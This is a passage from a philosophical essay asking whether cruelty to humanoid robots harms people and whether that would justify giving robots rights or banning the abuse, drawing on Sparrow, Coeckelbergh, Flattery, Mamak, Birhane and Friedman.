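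Abuse might also spread through witnesses. A study led by Taeshik Gong looked at customers who see another customer mistreat a service robot. Van der Hoeven reports in *When Robots Are Mistreated* that some imitate the incivility, while others feel empathy and treat the robot more kindly. Gong warns that the incivility may spread to the treatment of human staff, but his study concerned behaviour towards robots.

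None of these researchers had people mistreat a humanoid robot and then measured how they treated other people. The hypothesis that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat humans is therefore reasonable but has not been tested directly.

### Sparrow on cruelty and kindness

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, wanted to explain what is wrong with cruelty to robots without relying on carry-over. He observed that the long dispute over violent games and pornography had split researchers into two camps that scorned each other, and he saw little hope of settling the question for robots.

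In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) imagines an increasingly enraged owner beating a lifelike robot dog with a baseball bat while it cowers and cries out. Sparrow thinks the owner is doing something vicious even if he never harms a living creature, because vices consist partly of feelings and fantasies, and only a cruel person would take pleasure in torturing a robot.

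He does not feel the same way about kindness. Someone who pats a robot dog every day, walks it and gives it treats does not strike him as admirable. He defends this asymmetry first by arguing that failure counts against virtue more than against vice. An incompetent attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes people doubt that the helper really cared. He also draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness, so patting it isn't real kindness. Cruelty requires no such wisdom, so it can be real even when directed at a robot.

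Sparrow allows some exceptions. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog might show genuine kindness to it, and a person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs.

*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment on whether people share Sparrow's intuition. Wang and colleagues asked 146 Americans to rate the virtue of characters who treated robots in ways ranging from very cruel to very kind. On a ten-point scale, the cruellest characters mostly scored between 2 and 4 and the kindest between 7 and 9. The researchers concluded that people praise kindness to robots as much as they condemn cruelty.

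Their statistics support that conclusion only weakly. Answers to the three questions about whether an act was permissible agreed poorly with one another, with a reliability score of 0.288, when 0.7 is a common minimum. The researchers also inferred symmetry because a cubic curve fit the data well. But every cubic is symmetrical about its central point, which need not be where cruelty turns into kindness. Even with better statistics, a survey could not show whether Sparrow is right that people *should* not praise kindness to robots.

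### Coeckelbergh's reply

In *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, Coeckelbergh (2021) argues that vice requires knowledge as much as virtue does. Cruelty is deliberate, so a cruel person has to know something about the victim and how to hurt it. If ignorance of what a robot is prevents real kindness, it should also prevent real cruelty.

Coeckelbergh also thinks people could become kind by practising on robots. Just as a pilot acquires real skills in a simulator, someone might practise kindness on a robot in order to be kinder to people later, without any illusion about the machine. Sparrow says that kindness must go to a creature that can benefit from it. Coeckelbergh replies that this requires Sparrow to know which creatures can benefit, which is the question virtue ethics was supposed to avoid.

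Friedman needs only Sparrow's claim about cruelty, so she could stay out of the dispute over kindness. But Coeckelbergh's point about knowledge could work against her. He treats kindness and cruelty alike by accepting that both can be real, but someone could also treat them alike by denying that either is. On that view, a guest who knows that the receptionist feels nothing cannot be cruel to it. Sparrow's answer is a good one: the guest may still enjoy the look and sound of suffering, and this pleasure is ugly whatever he believes. But that answer does not cover a guest who hits the robot out of impatience and takes no pleasure in it.

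Another limitation of the simulator comparison is that researchers would have to check whether practice with robots shapes character. Flight simulators are useful because the skills carry over to real aircraft, and instructors can check that they do. If practice with robots carries over to character in the same way, cruelty to them could do real damage.

### What Friedman's wording requires

Friedman's words "damage" and "moral degradation" both describe people getting worse, which fits the causal reading much better than Sparrow's reading. His argument is mainly about what cruelty reveals about a person. The man with the baseball bat may have been cruel for years, and taking the robot away would not make him any less cruel.

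Friedman could borrow Aristotle's view that people acquire vices by practising them. Beating a robot receptionist every night might then make its owner crueller, even if he never hurt a person. This is still a causal claim, but about his character rather than his later conduct. Testing it would mean following people who regularly mistreat robots to see whether they become less compassionate.

Friedman's conclusion about society would follow from the causal reading, but the evidence supports only her cautious claim that the harm "may" occur. The virtue reading gives her a stronger case against anyone who enjoys a robot's apparent suffering, whatever the experiments find. That case gives people reason to think badly of him, but not to expect that he or society will get worse.

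## Does the harm justify giving robots rights?

Suppose researchers found that people who beat humanoid robots become crueller to each other. Societies would have a good reason to stop the beating, but it would not follow that robots should have a right not to be beaten. Many countries forbid owners to knock down historic buildings, but they do this for the sake of the people who value the buildings, not because the buildings have a right to stand.

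Northeastern University quotes Hartzog asking whether people want to prohibit some treatment of robots because of "what violence to the robot does to us as human beings". Within a few lines, he concludes that it would make sense to assign rights to robots. Friedman also moves from a prohibition to a right, and that step needs a defence.

### Who would hold the right?

Most philosophers who write about what a right is accept some version of the interest theory or the will theory. On the interest theory, which Joseph Raz defended, someone has a right when one of their interests is important enough to give other people a duty. For example, a child has a right to schooling because growing up ignorant would be bad for the child. According to *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, Joel Feinberg argued that only beings with interests, who want something, can have rights.

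By this test, a robot receptionist that feels nothing has no right against being slapped, because the slap isn't bad for it. It has an interest in staying in one piece only in the sense that a car has an interest in an oil change. The interests in Friedman's argument belong to the customer and the people he deals with later, so any right those interests create would belong to them.

On the will theory, which H. L. A. Hart defended, having a right means controlling someone else's duty. The holder can insist on the duty or waive it. Hart imagined a man who promises a friend to look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but only the friend can release the man from his promise, so the friend holds the right.

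A robot receptionist has no such control over anyone's duty. An engineer could program it to tell guests that they may hit it, but that permission would come from the manufacturer. If the law let the owner waive the duty, he could permit himself to beat the robot. If the law left the decision to a public prosecutor, beating the robot would be an ordinary criminal offence. Failing the will theory's test may not be decisive, because babies cannot waive duties either, which is a well-known difficulty for the theory. But babies easily pass the interest theory's test, while present robots fail both tests.

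Legal rights can be less demanding, since companies can own property and sign contracts without feeling anything. Legislators could likewise give humanoid robots a legal right against violence and appoint guardians to enforce it. But company rights are useful because they let thousands of shareholders own a factory and go to court under one name. It is harder to see what a robot's right would achieve that a ban on beating robots would not.

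In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Tobias Flattery avoids the problem by defining rights very broadly, as protections or assurances that a society gives to a being. His examples include a tenant's use of a parking space and a professor's entitlement to the title "Doctor". Under this definition, Friedman's conclusion follows easily from her premises, but it is much weaker than most people would expect when they hear that robots have rights.

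Gunkel and Coeckelbergh object that indirect arguments leave the robot itself out of consideration. Flattery replies that if the robot has no feelings, there is nobody to leave out. This reply defends the protections well but gives poor support for calling them "rights", because a robot with no claim to overlook seems to have no right in the ordinary sense.

In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) accept that mistreating robots may harm people, but they reject giving robots rights. They use Milgram's obedience experiment, in which the "learner" was an actor who received no shocks. Some participants were still badly shaken, and one checked the death notices in the local newspaper for fear of having killed the learner. Birhane and van Dijk compare a mistreated robot to the actor. They argue that the mistreatment can harm only the person who does it and perhaps society, which may have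 reasons to reject the practice, but that it does the robot no injustice.

Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real, whereas a hotel guest who slaps a robot knows it is a machine. That difference may affect how much the guest harms himself, but it gives no reason to think he has wronged the robot.

The choice between a right for robots and a duty owed to people would matter in practice. Suppose a therapist finds that a woman whose husband used to beat her recovers faster if she acts out hitting back at a humanoid robot, and that she becomes no harsher towards anyone. A duty owed to people would allow the therapy. If the robot had a right, the therapist would have to justify overriding it, even though the reason for creating the right would be absent in the woman's case. Friedman could add exceptions for cases like this, but with enough of them, the right would work just like a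 rule for protecting people.

### Bans, norms and where to draw the line

Laws against cruelty to animals show how a ban could work, since unlike property law, they apply to owners too. Flattery adds that a community of strict Kantians, who thought animals had no moral status, could have passed the same laws. He offers this in support of robot rights, but it also suggests that a legislature could protect robots from their owners without deciding whether robots have rights.

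Kamil Mamak, who works on robots and the law, considered such a ban in *Should Violence Against Robots Be Banned?* (2022). According to Flattery, Mamak was concerned about public violence and the discomfort it causes, and thought private violence should remain legal. Such a law would cover a customer who slaps a robot receptionist in a crowded lobby but not an owner who beats it after closing time. It would limit imitation but still let the owner damage his own character, just as most liberal societies let people drink alone even if it harms them.

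Friedman's argument also covers the robot's owner, but enforcement against owners is difficult because police rarely know what people do to their possessions at home. The easiest way to find out would be through the robot's own cameras, so protecting people's characters could mean letting police watch them in their homes.

In *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025), Mamak argues that the law should treat robots with the same features differently if their shapes differ. He reasons that mistreating a humanoid robot could harm people indirectly and sometimes directly, so humanoids should have more protection than other robots. Like Friedman, he bases the difference on human interests. But he argues only that humanoids should have more protection, so his position allows a robot dog to have some too.

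Degrees of protection would make the law easier to draft, because robots do not divide neatly into humanoids and others. Friedman uses Nyholm's spectrum, which has vacuum cleaners at one end and Sophia near the other. Pepper, a shiny white robot with a face, arms and a torso, is in the middle, and nobody would mistake it for a person. Friedman does not count Pepper as a humanoid, so a right for humanoids alone would let people kick it. Yet viewers of the abuse videos were about as angry on behalf of a simple two-legged robot as a humanoid, which suggests that protection should not be limited to robots as humanlike as Sophia.

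Anyone proposing such a law also has to explain why it should stop at robots. Flattery considers the worry that if people ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat others badly, the law should also ban a third glass of beer and stressful jobs such as policing. He answers that only very lifelike robots are a serious concern, and that deciding how much morality to put into law is difficult for everyone. This limits which robots a law would cover but leaves open how much harm would justify one. Alcohol's connection with violence is much better established than any effect of beating robots, yet most countries that worry about it restrict and tax drinking without banning it.

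Social norms are a milder option. A hotel can ask a guest who hits the robot receptionist to leave, and parents can tell a child to stop kicking a robot, as they would if the child were tearing up a doll. Norms also allow for exceptions that would be hard to write into a statute, such as an engineer kicking a robot to test its balance. They do little to restrain someone who enjoys being cruel in private, but a law would also be hard to enforce against him.

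### What the public would grant

For *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?*, De Graaf and colleagues surveyed people outside the debate. They recruited 200 Americans online in April 2020 and asked how strongly they would oppose or favour each of 20 rights on a seven-point scale. They took most of the rights from human rights treaties and a draft declaration on animal rights, and adapted them to machines, so the right to food, for instance, became access to energy.

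The answers fell into two main groups. The researchers called one group "sociopolitical" rights, such as voting, owning property and receiving fair wages, which averaged 3.43. The other group, which included freedom from abuse, averaged 5.11. They called these "computing" rights because most of them concern what a robot needs to work, such as energy, updates and maintenance.

This finding supports Friedman less than it appears to, because the respondents did not divide rights into positive and negative as she does. People who favoured freedom from abuse also tended to favour rights to energy and maintenance, which are positive rights. The right not to be shut down permanently is a negative right, but it fell into the less popular group. The researchers also suggest that people may have understood abuse of a robot as damage to somebody's property, in which case they were supporting a rule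 that already exists.

Respondents then rated 21 possible reasons for granting rights, assuming in each case that robots had the relevant feature. Compassion-related reasons, such as pain, feelings and conscience, averaged 4.76. Another group, made up mostly of cognitive abilities but also including a humanlike appearance, averaged 3.64. Friedman's argument depends on humanlike appearance only because, in her view, it makes mistreating robots dangerous for people, and none of the 21 reasons mentioned that danger. So although the survey shows that many people would protect robots from abuse, it doesn't show whether they would do so for her reason.

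Respondents also disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Support for computing rights averaged only 2.43 in a group of 32 respondents in which people aged 55 and over were prominent, but 6.10 in a group of 25 with many people under 30. The same law might seem like common decency to the younger group and absurd to the older one.

### Would robot rights cost people something?

Birhane and van Dijk mainly object that the debate about robot rights takes attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. They list biased software, the exploitation of human labour and the loss of privacy, all of which harm the least privileged people most. *Robot rights?* (2025), a later version of their paper, keeps this argument and adds a criticism of the lack of accountability among those who create and sell the systems.

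Much of this criticism is aimed at theorists who speculate about conscious machines or compare robots to enslaved people. Friedman does neither in her case for negative rights, and she starts with human welfare, as Birhane and van Dijk say ethics should. The existence of a worse problem does not show that her argument is wrong, but it does affect what legislators should do first. A biased system that rejects people's job applications has identifiable victims, whereas it is still a hypothesis that slapping robot receptionists harms people. Sweeney's worry about the regulatory cost to care homes is another reason to address the worse problem first.

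A more specific fear is that rights for machines would shelter the companies behind them. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane and two co-authors (2024) warn that once such ideas influence law, they threaten to make today's AI and robotics immune from legal accountability. A similar dispute had already arisen in Europe, when a draft report for the European Union suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" with their own rights and obligations. A coalition of politicians, researchers and industry leaders protested in an open letter. Making a robot liable for the damage it does may free its manufacturer from liability.

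A right against violence gives the robot no obligations, so it would not move liability in this way, but it could still benefit companies. For example, a security firm might use patrol robots that film everyone on a housing estate. A resident who knocks one over is liable for the damage. If the robots had human faces, the resident would also have violated their rights, so the firm could gain extra legal protection for its cameras by changing the robots' appearance. Friedman would need to prevent this, perhaps by making the offence depend on cruelty and not on the machine's shape alone.

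Fasel (2025), in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, discusses the fear that robot rights would blur the line between people and machines and so erode human rights. Fasel thinks the fear is justified, and that the main threat comes from basing a robot's entitlements on its individual characteristics. If robots had rights because they were intelligent, for example, someone might ask why a person with severe dementia should have the same rights as everybody else. Fasel proposes giving entitlements to robots as members of a group, which he calls a "quasi species". Human beings would then keep their rights because they are human, however intelligent robots became.

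Friedman's proposal already has this form, since the rights would belong to humanoid robots as a group. It also carries less of the risk that worries Fasel, because Friedman doesn't base the protection on any ability of the robots. But her reasoning could weaken human rights in another way. People usually think that prisoners have a right not to be tortured because torture is terrible for them. If the law also used the word "right" for rules that exist only to benefit others, people might more easily come to see the prisoner's right as a matter of what torture does to the guards. Fasel's quasi species would not help prevent this, but calling the protection of robots a ban instead of a right would.

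### Why build them at all?

If humanoid robots put people's characters at risk, the simplest remedy is to make fewer of them, as Nyholm proposed. Flattery thinks anyone who accepts the indirect argument should prefer this by default. Robot rights would protect the source of a danger that people had created, while a society without such robots would not face that danger and would avoid a divisive legal change. Kant did not have this option with dogs, which exist whether or not people want them, but people decide whether and how to make robots.

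Flattery therefore proposes that designers should, other things being equal, minimise the appearance of sentience in robots that people will deal with. This goes further than the proposal by some ethicists that a robot's mechanical nature should be transparent. A see-through panel showing the circuits might satisfy them, but not Flattery, because people react to a cry of pain even when they can see the wires. He is concerned with reactions that people can't help having, and doesn't ask designers to prevent every attachment. Some owners treat robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and in the 1970s people kept pet rocks.

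The principle allows exceptions. A lifelike robot might provide health care that a plainer one could not, or help some people become kinder. For robots like these, rights or a ban could still be useful as a second safeguard.

Friedman's own work gives her reasons to agree. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*, Friedman (2025) warns that societies "should not be so quick to integrate" humanoid robots before dealing with the ethical concerns they raise. She ends her 2025 article by asking whether the technology's value is worth its risks and whether precautions could eliminate those risks. This is close to Flattery's position, although Friedman's caution covers much more than violence, including her worries about people who treat their robots lovingly.

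She developed that worry through ubuntu, a family of African philosophies often summed up as "I am because we are". In ubuntu, being fully human is a moral achievement. People become more human by showing traits such as compassion and generosity in relationships with other people, and they have an obligation to do so. Friedman argues that a robot cannot take part in such relationships, which require equality, reciprocity and solidarity. Her example is Chuck, a Texan in a documentary who takes a humanoid robot, Harmony, on a road trip as his romantic partner. Chuck may come to care for Harmony, but Harmony only simulates caring for him. Spending his limited time on the robot leaves him less time for people, and so fewer chances to become a better person.

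Friedman considers the reply that robots can also bring people together. The robot Kaspar, for example, is meant to help autistic children open up to others. Friedman accepts that this may happen, but says the moral growth would then come from the children's relationships with people. Her view is therefore rather lopsided, since she holds that relations with robots cannot by themselves make anyone more fully human, yet mistreating robots may damage a person directly. She could make the two claims match by saying that robots improve or harm character only through habits that people carry into their dealings with each other. Her argument for rights would then depend even more on evidence that people carry these habits over.

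Negative rights need not encourage the bonds that worry Friedman. Laws against cruelty protect laboratory rats without leading many people to befriend them, and a right against violence would still let Chuck put Harmony away and go out to meet somebody. A man who beats his robot is also no closer to other people than Chuck is.

However, the word "rights" could itself encourage people to think of robots as partners. Friedman denies that people and robots are equals partly because they do not have equal rights and moral status. Granting robots some rights would narrow the legal gap, but Harmony would be just as unable to return Chuck's affection. He might reasonably take the law as a sign that society regards Harmony as more than a possession, and find it easier to think of the robot as a partner. No study has tested whether legal rights would influence people in this way. A ban on cruelty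 carries less of this risk because it restricts Chuck's behavior without suggesting that Harmony has a claim on him.
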